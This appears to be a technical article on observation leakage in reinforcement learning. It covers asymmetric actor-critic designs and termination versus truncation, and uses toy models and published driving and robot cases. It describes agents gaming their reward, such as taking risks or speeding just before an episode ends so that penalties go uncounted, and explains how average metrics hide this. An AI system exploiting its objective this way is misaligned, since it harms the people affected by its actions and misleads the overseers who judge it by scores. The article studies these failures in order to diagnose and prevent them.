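# Observation leakage in reinforcement learning: when a policy uses information meant only for the value estimate

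## Policies, value estimates and information available only in training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make well-rewarded actions more frequent. Many such systems train two neural networks together. The policy, or actor, chooses the actions. The value estimate, or critic, predicts future reward, and the training algorithm uses that prediction to judge the policy's choices. Engineers often give the critic extra information to improve its predictions, which they can do because they discard the critic after training. Observation leakage is a fault in which the policy also receives that information.

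As an example, a simulated car has to drive a route through a town. At each short time step, the simulator holds a *state*, a complete description of the situation that includes the car's position and speed, every other vehicle, the traffic lights and the length of route still to drive. The policy receives an *observation*, usually only a part of the state, and outputs an action such as steering or braking. The simulator then moves everything forward by one step and issues a reward, say 1 for each step of progress along the route. An *episode* is a single run from start to finish, which in this example ends at the goal.

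*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much like this one. Its policy takes as input a bird's-eye image of the surroundings and a few measurements, such as speed and the current speed limit. The policy earns reward for the share of the route it completes, and a collision ends the episode.

### How the value estimate steers the policy

The policy's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of the episode, and not merely at the next step. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

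$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Murphy also interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at the next step, so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. Jaeger and colleagues use a discount of 0.99 with ten simulator steps per second, so they are in effect optimising over about ten seconds of driving.

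The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows its current policy. The true value function of a complicated task is unknown, so a network called the critic approximates it from experience. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

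The advantage decides what the policy learns. In the form given by Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the direction of improvement for the policy is

$$\nabla J(\pi) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The term $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the change to the network's weights that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by a positive advantage pushes the weights that way; a negative advantage pushes them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

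Suppose the critic predicts a return of 12 as the car nears a junction. In one episode the car brakes for a cyclist and the return is 14. The estimated advantage is +2, so the update makes braking at such junctions more likely. In another episode the car accelerates and hits the cyclist, and the return is 3, for an estimated advantage of −9. Had the critic wrongly predicted 20, both estimates would have been negative, and the update from the first episode would have discouraged braking. A poor value estimate therefore harms the policy, even though the critic does not choose the car's actions.

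The training algorithm often estimates the advantage before the episode ends. After a single step, it can use $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the reward just received, plus the critic's estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the old one. Using the critic's estimate in place of rewards not yet collected is called *bootstrapping*.

### Partial observability and the asymmetric design

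The formulas so far have given both networks the full state $s$, but a real car can't observe all of it. On a long straight road, its camera may produce the same picture 200 metres from the goal as it does two kilometres away. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where a picture of a door could come from many different places, and each place may call for a different action. A task of this kind is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

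The missing facts are available in a simulator, which cannot run without them. NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information*, a page from a robotics course, lists ground friction and exact object poses among the data that are easy to read from a simulation but hard to obtain on a physical robot. Such *privileged information* is no use to a policy that will later have to drive without it. The critic can use it because only the policy goes into the car, so the critic's inputs need not be available outside the simulator. An *asymmetric actor-critic* therefore gives the critic inputs that the policy does not get. In the formula for improving the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ becomes $\pi(a \mid o)$, where $o$ is the observation, while the critic still receives the state.

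Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) brought the design to image-based robot learning in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and move it to a target position. The critic received the full simulator state, including joint positions and velocities, while the actor received only camera images with depth. This asymmetry markedly improved learning. By also randomising textures, lighting and camera position during training, they produced policies that worked on a physical arm without training on real data. They did not claim the underlying idea was new, and cited earlier multi-agent work in which the actor and critic had different inputs.

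It is unclear how much hidden information those experiments involved. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, observe that each image showed nearly the whole workspace, unobstructed. The actor's difficulty was therefore to extract a compact state from a large image. The car's goal distance is a harder case because, on the straight road, the actor cannot recover it from the images.

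Asymmetric critics are now common well beyond robot arms. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) use one in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* to train quadrotors that chase each other using cameras. For language models, *Le Critique* (2026) proposes giving oracle answers or grading rubrics only to the value function. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that any privileged signal that depends on the state, not just the whole state, leaves the policy's updates unbiased, provided it stays in the critic.

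### Why a critic benefits from the goal distance

Suppose the car covers the same distance at every step and earns a reward of 1 per step, with no discounting. Suppose also that at some point on the straight road it has from 1 to 20 steps left, all equally likely, and that the observation is the same in every case. The return is then the number of steps left.

A critic without the goal distance must predict the same value for all twenty cases. If the training algorithm fits it to complete observed returns by squared error, the best single prediction is their mean, (1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5. The returns vary around that mean with a variance of (20² − 1) / 12 = 33.25, a standard deviation of almost 5.8. A critic with the goal distance as an input can predict every return with zero error, from 20 when there are 20 steps left to 1 when there is 1 left.

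| | Critic without goal distance | Critic with goal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with 20 steps left | 10.5 | 20 |
| Estimated advantage of ordinary driving there | +9.5 | 0 |
| Prediction with 1 step left | 10.5 | 1 |
| Estimated advantage of ordinary driving there | −9.5 | 0 |
| Variance of the return around the prediction | 33.25 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, the policy is rewarded for whatever it did far from the goal and penalised for whatever it did close by, although the driving was identical. These errors do not depend on the action, so they cancel over enough episodes, but that can take many episodes. If two actions differ in true worth by one unit of reward, noise of this size means that each needs around 270 samples before the gap between their averages is two standard errors from zero. Adding the goal distance to the critic's input removes that noise and requires only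 one extra number.

The same pattern appears in trained networks. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents to balance a pole in episodes with a fixed time limit. When the agent received the remaining time as an input, its value estimate learned the decline in expected return as the limit approached, but without that input the estimate settled on a constant. Because the whole agent received the remaining time, including the policy, the comparison shows how the input affects a value estimate but not what happens when it is withheld from the policy. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, by Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, provides a theoretical counterpart by deriving error bounds for simple linear critics. The bound for a critic without the state contains an extra term for situations that differ but look alike,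 which is absent from the bound for a critic with the state.

A better critic may not produce a visibly better policy. Jaeger and colleagues gave only the critic the remaining route length, the time until a timeout, and three countdowns for penalties and infractions. They describe these inputs as unnecessary for driving but helpful for predicting reward. With them, the driving score went from 42 to 41 and route completion from 93 to 94 per cent, both well within the spread between training runs. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a language model trained on mathematics problems. When only the critic had the reference answer, training reward rose faster and the critic's predictions explained more of the variation in returns. Accuracy on a separate competition test also rose faster but peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting to the small training set. There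 is thus a strong case that giving only the critic the goal distance reduces variance, but the evidence that it improves final performance is mixed.

### Termination and truncation

The value of 1 for a car one step from its goal assumes, by convention, that nothing after the goal counts, but not every episode ends that way. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending that the interface's predecessor treated as one.

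A *termination* depends on the state. The car has reached its goal, or crashed, and the training objective counts no further reward or cost. A *truncation* is a cut for convenience: the car could have driven on, but the time allotted to the episode ran out. The two call for different treatment when the training algorithm computes the target $y$ towards which it adjusts the critic's prediction. Following Pardo and colleagues, the one-step target is

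$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{at every other step, truncations included} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state just reached. At a termination the training algorithm ignores the critic's estimate for $s'$ and puts zero in its place. At a truncation that estimate stands in for the part of the drive that the simulator never ran.

Suppose the car is six steps from the goal and the time limit ends the episode after one more step. The correct target is 6, which is the reward of 1 for that step plus the critic's estimate of 5 for the remaining steps. Code that records the time limit as a termination produces a target of 1. The critic then receives conflicting targets for the same situation, depending on whether time ran out, and its estimate drifts towards an average of them.

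Training code often stores episodes consecutively in a single buffer, so the entry after a truncated step belongs to the next episode and can't provide the truncated episode's continuation value. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for computing these quantities on graphics processors, therefore requires the caller to supply that value separately. For a terminated episode, it uses zero.

The designer decides whether to label reaching the goal as a termination. A physical car still has a speed and traffic around it after it arrives. If the goal is a termination, the return excludes everything that happens afterward, so a policy that can detect that the goal is near can increase its return by driving in ways that would be dangerous a moment later.

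### What counts as observation leakage

*Observation leakage* occurs when the policy receives a feature that the designer intended only for the value estimate, or a close substitute for it. In the simplest case, a programmer adds the distance to the goal to an observation that both networks share. Substitutes are harder to notice. Pardo and colleagues point out that when the time limit never varies, the time elapsed provides the same information as the time remaining, and an agent can count the elapsed time itself. Similarly, on routes of a fixed length, an odometer reading reveals the distance to the goal. A *proxy input* is a permitted input from which the policy can work out one reserved for the value estimate.

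This definition is slightly stricter than the usual statement of the rule. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) allows the critic privileged information as long as the policy does not *use* it. A policy might receive the goal distance and ignore it, at least for a while, but nothing in the training procedure prevents it from using the input later if that raises the return. It therefore makes sense to say that the leak begins when the policy receives the input, and to treat the effect on behaviour as a separate question.

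The definition of leakage also necessarily depends on what the designer wants. *RegHarness* (2026), which concerns robot agents that act by writing code, counts object poses, success thresholds and numbers tuned against ground truth as leakage if they reach the running model or the code that the policy executes. It exempts camera data, the task text and the final success signal, though another team could reasonably have forbidden the success signal.

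Goal distance can also be either a legitimate policy input or a leak, depending on the task. A car that must stop at a particular kerb needs to know how far away the kerb is, and withholding the distance would only make the task harder. Pinto and colleagues gave their actor an image of the desired outcome because it could hardly place the block without one. Pardo and colleagues go further and recommend giving the policy the remaining time whenever the task really does end at a fixed moment. But if a car is meant to drive the last hundred metres exactly as it drove the first, the distance to its goal is a leak. An auditor who finds goal distance in a policy's input therefore has to know which behaviour the designer intended.

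## How a goal-distance input produces unsafe behaviour

If the training objective excludes whatever happens after the goal, a policy that receives the goal distance can time its risks so that any harm comes after the goal and is not penalised. Pardo and colleagues mention more generally that an agent maximising its reward over a fixed period may learn to take more risks as the period runs out. The model below illustrates this effect for the car with invented numbers and does not describe any real system.

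### A model with twenty steps

Suppose a route takes exactly 20 steps and the episode ends when the car reaches the goal. At each step the car either drives carefully, which earns no reward, or takes a risk, such as cutting in closely ahead of another vehicle. The risk earns a reward of 0.2 immediately, because the car gains ground, but leads to a penalty of 1 three steps later, when the other vehicle has to brake hard. (A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10 would be equivalent, since only the expected return matters.) The training objective includes the penalty only if the episode is still running when the penalty occurs. The model uses no discounting and leaves out the reward for ordinary progress, which is the same either way.

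A risk taken at step 1 earns a reward of 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 1 at step 4, for a net loss of 0.8. The same is true of every risk up to step 17, whose penalty arrives at step 20. Risks taken at steps 18, 19 and 20 earn the full 0.2 because the episode ends at step 20, before their penalties arrive.

If the policy receives the goal distance, it can act differently at these last three steps. It then gets its highest return, +0.6, by driving carefully for 17 steps and taking the risk at the last three.

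Suppose the policy doesn't receive the goal distance, has no memory or clock, and its other observations stay the same throughout the route. Its input is then identical at every step, so it must take the risk with the same probability $p$ each time. Always taking the risk earns 20 × 0.2 = 4 and incurs 17 penalties of 1, for a return of −13. The expected return for any $p$ is $-13p$, so the best policy never takes the risk and gets a return of 0.

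The training algorithm reaches these two results through the advantage. Early in training, the policy occasionally tries the risky action at every point on the route. With the goal distance as an input, the algorithm can raise the probability of the risky action in the last three steps, where its advantage is positive, and lower it everywhere else. Without the input, all twenty steps adjust the same probability. Seventeen push it down with a strength of 0.8 each and three push it up with a strength of 0.2 each, for a total of −13.

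The result is the same if only the critic receives the goal distance. The critic correctly predicts that taking risks late increases the expected return, but the policy cannot confine its risks to the last three steps. If both networks receive the goal distance, the more accurate critic makes the exploit easier to learn. Without the goal distance in the critic, the training algorithm would need about 6,650 samples of each action to detect a gain of 0.2, given the noise calculated earlier. Even that is little protection, because Jaeger and colleagues trained their final driving policy on 300 million samples.

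If the trip continues past the goal, as a real one would, the penalties for the three late risks apply, and the three risks together have a net value of 3 × (0.2 − 1) = −2.4.

| Policy | Return in training | Return if the trip continues past the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 0 |
| Risk in the last three steps only | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Risk at every step | −13 | −16 |

When the policy learns to take the late risks, its training score rises from 0 to +0.6, but its real performance falls from 0 to −2.4. Over ten consecutive goals, the late risks would add 6 to its training score and subtract 24 from its real performance.

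The closest published model is the Last Moment problem of Pardo and colleagues. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping leads to a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step until time runs out. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input learns to wait and jump at the last step, for a return of 1. An agent without that input does best by never jumping, because jumping at the start of a 20-step episode would return 1 − 19 = −18. Pardo and colleagues also saw a simulated one-legged robot throw itself forward at the end of its time, in a way that would have made it fall had the run continued. Such behaviour is correct if the task ends there, but not for a car that has to keep driving.

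### When a policy takes the risk without the input

The example generalises. Let the risk gain $b$ at once and cost $c$ after a delay of $k$ steps, on a route of $T$ steps, where $T$ is at least $k$. A policy that takes the risk at every step earns $Tb$ and pays $(T-k)c$, because the last $k$ costs never fall due. It does better than a careful policy when

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, so a policy without the goal distance stays careful. The gap between the two sides shrinks on shorter routes. With four steps, the right side is 0.25 and the policy is still careful. With three steps, the right side is 0 because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. The policy then takes every risk, even though it has no input showing where the goal is.

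Equivalently, taking the risk raises the expected return whenever the chance that the episode will end before the penalty arrives is greater than $1 - b/c$, which is 80 per cent in the example. For a policy that can't distinguish one step from another, that chance is $k/T$, or 15 per cent. A policy that sees the goal distance can tell that the chance is 0 per cent for most of the route and 100 per cent at the end.

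A less exact input can do nearly as much damage, since it only has to raise the chance of escaping the penalty above 80 per cent. Suppose the policy has a step counter instead of the goal distance, and routes last 19, 20 or 21 steps with equal probability. At step 18 the chance of escaping the penalty is two in three, so the policy still avoids risks. From step 19 on, escape is certain, and the policy takes an average of two risks per route, compared with three when the length was fixed.

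Discounting has little effect on this, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a cost three steps later still counts for 97 per cent of its size.

### Why the exploit usually needs two faults

Unless the route is very short, the unsafe behaviour requires both an episode boundary that discards costs and an input that reveals the boundary to the policy. If the training objective counted the costs that arrive after the goal, taking a risk would lose 0.8 at each of the twenty steps. The policy would then have no reason to drive differently near the end, so a designer can remove the exploit by changing the boundary, even if the policy still receives the goal distance. If the boundary discards costs but the policy can't detect it, the policy can't collect the late gains without also taking seventeen losses. On very short routes, the boundary alone produces the behaviour, and hiding the goal distance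 doesn't prevent it.

Existing driving systems differ in the goal information they give the policy and in how they handle the end of a run. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the policy the number of waypoints left on its route, but treats running out of time as a truncation, so later costs still count. *Formula RL* (Remonda, Krebs and colleagues, 2021) also treats reaching the step limit as a truncation for simulated racing cars, which produced a higher training reward than treating it as a termination. *DriveZero* (2026) gives the policy goal points, but ends the simulated run only for serious safety events and not for reaching the goal.

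In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) describe a traffic simulation system they built. They remove each car from the scene once it reaches its goal, because they consider it "ill-defined" what the car should do next. The actor and critic share a layer that receives the car's position relative to the goal. Together, these features make an end-of-episode effect possible, though not inevitable. A policy can exploit the boundary only if some manoeuvre raises its reward before arrival and would lower it afterwards. A collision on the way to the goal still brings an immediate penalty in this system.

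### Hurrying to collect a goal reward

In the twenty-step model, the car gains by avoiding penalties. A reward for arriving adds a separate incentive to arrive sooner, because discounting reduces the reward's value with each step.

The settings used by Cornelisse and colleagues show roughly how large this incentive is. Their agents earn 1 for reaching the goal and lose 0.75 for a collision, with a discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps per second. Reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth 0.818, and reaching it in 10 is worth 0.904, an increase of almost 0.087. Given the collision penalty, an agent could accept up to about an 11 per cent chance of collision to save that one second and still break even. A collision does not end the episode, so the agent could still collect the goal reward afterwards. The trained agents collided far less often, in an average of 0.44 per cent of cases per test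 scene, presumably because a car can usually hurry without hitting anything.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) write in *SPACER* that rewarding agents on arrival and then removing them, as some earlier work does, gives them a reason to accelerate unnaturally towards the goal. They address this partly by training agents both with and without the goal as an input, so that the agents rely on it less.

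Any policy trained with a discounted goal reward has some reason to drive faster, whether or not it receives the goal distance. The input affects where the policy hurries. From 100 steps away, arriving one step sooner adds only 0.0037 to the present value of a goal reward of 1. At the last step before the goal, it adds 0.01, or 2.7 times as much. A policy with the goal distance can drive normally for most of the route and hurry near the end, while a policy without it has to make one compromise between normal driving and hurrying for the whole route. If the car also disappears on arrival, it never has to brake from the speed it has reached, so the return also omits any later penalty for that speed.

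A deadline can produce the same haste without any discounting. In another small problem from Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue gives a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place. Overtaking gives an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and that overtaking leaves it where it was in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. With two steps left, its best plan is to stay in the queue first and overtake only if it fails to move up. This plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking straight away. With one step left, overtaking becomes the better choice, at 0.8 compared with 0.5 for staying, even though only the remaining time has changed.

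### Ending an episode early

An agent may also gain by ending the episode before the goal, if the penalty for ending it is smaller than the total penalty for the remaining steps. Designers often give a small penalty at each step to discourage dawdling. Suppose the car loses 1 point at every step, and a crash loses it 5 points and ends the episode. From 20 steps away, the car loses 20 points by driving to the goal but only 5 by crashing at once, so crashing gives it a better score.

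A policy that receives the goal distance will crash when more than five steps remain and drive on when fewer remain, so it is dangerous far from the goal rather than near it. A policy that does not receive the goal distance will also crash if it always starts 20 steps away. Withholding the input therefore does not fix the problem, which comes entirely from how the objective values the end of an episode.

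In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) traces the problem to training code normally setting the value after a termination to zero. Zero is neutral only if rewards average zero. When rewards are negative, zero is better than anything the agent could get by continuing, so the agent learns to return to the state in which it failed. Kobayashi tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to balance, adding a constant to the rewards to make them all positive or all negative. With a training algorithm based on PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, the average score using zero was 5,501 when rewards were positive and 36 when they were negative. A method that deliberately sets the value after termination too low scored 8,003 with positive rewards and 6,020 with negative ones.

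When rewards were negative, that method did worse than the usual zero in one version of a task where an arm has to reach a target. Still, the pendulum results show that a constant a designer might consider harmless can have a large effect.

Even without failing, an agent may do better by not pursuing its goal. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers simulated pedestrians who should reach a goal while using as little energy as possible. Standing still also uses energy, but only until the episode's time limit, so if the limit is too short, a pedestrian uses less energy by standing still than by walking. Walking uses less energy only if the episode lasts more than twice as long as the walk would take at the most efficient speed. For example, a 20-second walk needs an episode of more than 40 seconds.

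When rewards are positive, ending an episode early acts as a punishment, and some designers use it deliberately. Jaeger and colleagues end the episode at a collision and subtract 1, so the car also loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. The punishment therefore depends on how much reward is left. Their reward adds up to 100 over a whole route. If the route is 1.5 kilometres long and the car drives at 10 metres per second, the drive takes 1,500 steps. With their discount of 0.99, a collision far from the goal forfeits about 6.7 of future reward, for a total loss of 7.7. One second from the goal, it forfeits about 0.6, for a total loss of 1.6. The punishment is almost four fifths smaller, although the collision is just as serious. Jaeger and colleagues give the remaining route length only to the critic, so their policy cannot use that input to decide when to take risks.

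### Why average scores hide the behaviour

An engineer who follows the average return during training will mistake the exploit for an improvement. In the twenty-step model, the curve rises from 0 to +0.6, just as it would if the car had learned to drive slightly better. A separate evaluation may not correct this mistake. If its episodes also end at the goal, its results include the gains from the three late risks but none of the losses.

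Counting the risky actions directly is better, but averaging them over the whole route can hide a consistent pattern. A policy that takes a risk on each of the last three steps before the goal has a risk rate of 15 per cent on a 20-step route, but only 0.3 per cent on a 1,000-step route. The lower rate could easily be mistaken for occasional errors, even though the policy takes the same risks near the goal on both routes.

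Standard driving metrics are averages of this kind. Cornelisse and colleagues report the percentage of agents in each scene that collided at any point, and their agents are removed on arrival, so they can't collide afterwards. The driving score used by Jaeger and colleagues multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction, but does not record whether an infraction happened at the start of the route or ten metres from the end.

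Two policies can take risks equally often on average but have different faults. Suppose one policy takes the risk at random on 15 per cent of steps and another takes it only on the last three steps. On a 20-step route, each takes three risks on average and loses 2.4 if the trip continues past the goal. In training, however, the random policy scores −1.95 and the other scores +0.6, so further training will tend to remove the random risks and leave the late ones.

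## Documented cases of policies that act on the goal, the route or the episode's end

There appears to be no published case of a driving or robot policy that receives a goal distance meant for the critic and becomes unsafe near its goal. Researchers have documented parts of this exact failure, and a few of their cases closely resemble it.

### Policies that receive the remaining time

The most direct evidence that a policy will exploit knowing when an episode will end comes from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot mentioned earlier, which earns reward for moving forward. Pardo and colleagues trained it in episodes of 300 steps, with and without the remaining time as an input. Only the robot with that input learned to throw itself forward at the end, gaining some extra distance. The jump, which they call a "photo finish", is visible in the robot's average final pose, so it was not an accident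 of one episode.

This closely resembles the failure, because the robot gave up its balance only when the fall would not count. But Pardo and colleagues supplied the remaining time on purpose, in a task they treated as really ending at step 300.

Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper in 200-step episodes to keep moving indefinitely, by treating the time limit as a truncation. That robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, so short episodes alone do not force a policy to fall at the end. It didn't receive the remaining time, however, so the result does not show whether the same change would have stopped the jump in a robot that did.

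Access to the remaining time can also make a policy more passive. In a small grid world from the same work, each move loses the agent 1 point, two goals are worth 50 and 20 points, and the episode lasts three steps. An agent with the remaining time as an input went to the closest goal if it could still get there. Otherwise it stood still, because moving would have lost points with no benefit. An agent without that input set off for the closest goal even when it could not arrive in time.

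The queue of cars described earlier resembles driving more closely. Pardo and colleagues trained policies on a version in which the car starts nine places from the exit. The policy that received the remaining time learned to wait or overtake depending on both the time left and the car's distance from the exit. Policies that did not receive the time settled on fixed strategies, which varied between training runs.

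The earlier calculation for a car one place from the exit extends to a car two places away. With four steps left, waiting first gives the car an 87 per cent chance of arriving, against 84 per cent if it overtakes. With three steps left, overtaking is slightly better, at 78 per cent against 77. A collision has no penalty of its own in this problem and only forfeits the chance of reaching the exit, so the car loses less by crashing as that chance shrinks. Pardo and colleagues built this toy problem to show the effect, and its policy was supposed to adapt to the deadline. It shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy, but not how often it does so in a realistic simulator.

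A robot may also fall near its goal for an unrelated reason, so an engineer can't conclude from the fall alone that an input has leaked. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) describes a Hopper that has to reach a given position but jumps towards the final goal and cannot recover its balance. To an observer, this would look much like the photo finish. The likely cause is an assumption in one of the training methods under comparison, that the best action for reaching an intermediate goal is also the best for reaching a distant one. That assumption can favour short-sighted actions in a hopping robot. The goal was a legitimate input here, so the case resembles leakage only in its outcome.

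### Simulated cars that vanish at their goals

In driving, the closest case is the traffic simulation by Cornelisse and colleagues, in which cars disappear when they reach their goals. Each scene recreates nine seconds of traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives. One shared policy controls up to 64 cars. Each car starts where its counterpart in the recording started, and has 91 steps to come within 2 metres of where that counterpart was when the recording ended. The policy receives the goal's position relative to the car, the car's own speed and size, and the roads and vehicles within 50 metres, but it has no memory and doesn't receive the elapsed time.

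Chang and colleagues criticise this set-up, among others, for encouraging unnatural acceleration. They add that cars left in the scene mostly stopped at the goal, which was also unrealistic. Removing the cars also empties the road, so the scene becomes easier as it goes on.

The reward function helps explain the acceleration. It rewards arrival and penalises collisions and leaving the road, but has no term for comfort or speed, so a car can arrive at any speed without penalty. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from the point where it counts as having arrived. At a steady speed, it needs two seconds. At the policy's maximum acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it needs about one and a half seconds and arrives at 16 metres per second, or 58 kilometres per hour instead of 36. With discounting, arriving earlier adds about 0.04 to the return for a goal reward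 of 1.

Chang and colleagues mention the acceleration to explain a choice in their own design but do not give speeds near the goal, so it is uncertain how much the cars really accelerate there. They report that ordinary self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, scored 0.327 for the realism of speed and acceleration, against 0.411 for their own method. But their method also trains the policy to resemble a model of human driving, so the difference can't be attributed to the way episodes end.

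The results of Cornelisse and colleagues do not settle the matter either. In the test scenes, 99.81 per cent of cars reached their goals, 0.31 per cent left the road and a small share collided. These figures include many cars that start right beside their goals. On the training scenes, leaving those cars out raises the off-road rate from 0.26 to 0.6 per cent. None of these figures would show a burst of speed in the last second if it caused no collision.

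Cornelisse and colleagues observed a different kind of haste, in which the risk arises far from the goal rather than just before it. In the scenes with the most failures, some cars had goals much further away than others. With only 91 steps available, these cars tried to squeeze past other vehicles and through narrow lanes, and they collided or left the road more often. The policy cannot observe the time, but every car in training has the same limit, so a long distance to the goal is a sign that time is short.

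This set-up makes an end-of-episode effect possible, but the goal position is not a leaked input, because the car needs it to know where to go. A designer can therefore create the conditions for the exploit even when each network receives the right inputs.

Sisask and colleagues give their policy the number of waypoints left on its route, but their training counts reward beyond the time limit. They examined the policy's failures in the CARLA driving simulator in some detail. The model that scored better on most of the route-completion tests still took wrong turns, got stuck facing oncoming cars, ran stop signs and found a way around the penalty for red lights. None of these failures involves extra risk near the last waypoint, which is what the two-fault explanation predicts. However, Sisask and colleagues were not testing for an end-of-episode effect and could have missed a small one.

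Jaeger and colleagues anticipated a similar problem when they trained a version of their policy on nuPlan, a simulator that runs each scene for 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. Almost all of their reward comes from progress along the route, so a car that had finished would have had no more reward to gain. They added a small constant reward for every step to give the car a reason to avoid infractions after arriving. They justify this bonus by the structure of the reward rather than by observed crashes, so it shows that they recognised the hazard but not that a policy exploited it.

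### Routes drawn into the policy's input

A policy can also depend too heavily on an input it is supposed to have. In the CARLA version of their system, Jaeger and colleagues drew the planned route into the bird's-eye image that the policy receives. The route came from A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. It was meant to show the car which way to turn at intersections, but it also specified a lane at every point in between.

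An earlier system, Roach, kept its policy in the lane planned by A\* by ending the episode if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from it. Because A\* plans lane changes without regard to traffic, Roach often changed lanes into the path of another vehicle. Jaeger and colleagues removed this restriction from their reward, but their car still followed the planned lane most of the time and still crashed while changing lanes on highways. They suspect that the policy had learned to steer by the drawn route and ignore the road and its lane markings.

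They then drew the route only inside intersections. They also enlarged the area the image covers and reduced the image's resolution from five pixels per metre to two. The comparison used their smaller training runs.

| | Route drawn throughout | Route drawn only inside intersections |
|---|---|---|
| View ahead, behind and to each side | 30, 8 and 19 m | 78, 50 and 64 m |
| Rate of vehicle collisions | 1.41 | 0.91 |
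| Rate of route deviations | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Route completion | 94% | 63% |
| Driving score | 41 | 31 |

Jaeger and colleagues attribute the fall in collisions both to fewer bad lane changes caused by the drawn route and to the new policy's ability to see approaching vehicles much sooner. Without a run that changed only the drawing, their separate contributions cannot be determined. The rise in wrong turns is easier to connect to the route, because a policy that had relied on the drawing to steer would now have much less of it to follow, although the lower resolution may also have made intersections harder to read.

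Much of the loss disappeared when the policy trained on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, with larger batches. It then completed 82 per cent of its routes and achieved a driving score of 64, but it still missed highway exits. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that a deviation rate of exactly zero is typical of policies that rely on the drawn route in this way. A designer could easily mistake that rate for excellent navigation.

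This case differs considerably from observation leakage. The designers meant the policy to have the route, the danger came at planned lane changes rather than near the goal, and the policy gained nothing from the end of an episode. It is similar in that the policy used an input for more than its designers intended, and removing the reward for doing so was not enough to stop it. If a policy already steers well by the drawn lane, training puts little pressure on it to learn another way.

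### Routes taken from recorded human drives

Some developers have given their driving policies the path that the human driver went on to take, which is information no car on the road could have. They did this in Waymax, a simulator built on the Waymo recordings, because the route information that a proper test requires is not public. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this can leak the answer, because the policy is supposed to find a good path itself. They write that Gigaflow received the lane in which the human had driven, and that V-Max received the human's detailed path, which left almost no steering decisions to make. They chose nuPlan for their own tests partly because it specifies a route as blocks of road, without revealing the human's lane.

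Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) also point out in *V-Max* that a recorded path ends wherever the human driver was when the recording time ran out. If the path ends just before a traffic light, this suggests that the light was red. If it ends in the middle of an intersection, the driver had probably stopped to let others pass. A policy could learn to stop wherever its path ends, and so obey a red light without having learned what a red light means. Stopping at the end of a path that falls just short of an intersection can also keep the policy out of a collision.

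The criticism only partly fits V-Max's inputs as described. V-Max reconstructs possible routes from the map by starting in the lane closest to the car and following the lanes that lead on from it. It keeps the ten routes that come closest to the human's final position, but these routes need not end where the human stopped. The policy receives the route that contains the human's path, as ten points spaced 5 metres apart. These points no longer hint at where the human stopped, but they still show which way the human went, and probably in which lane. A navigation system would also provide the turn, though not necessarily the lane.

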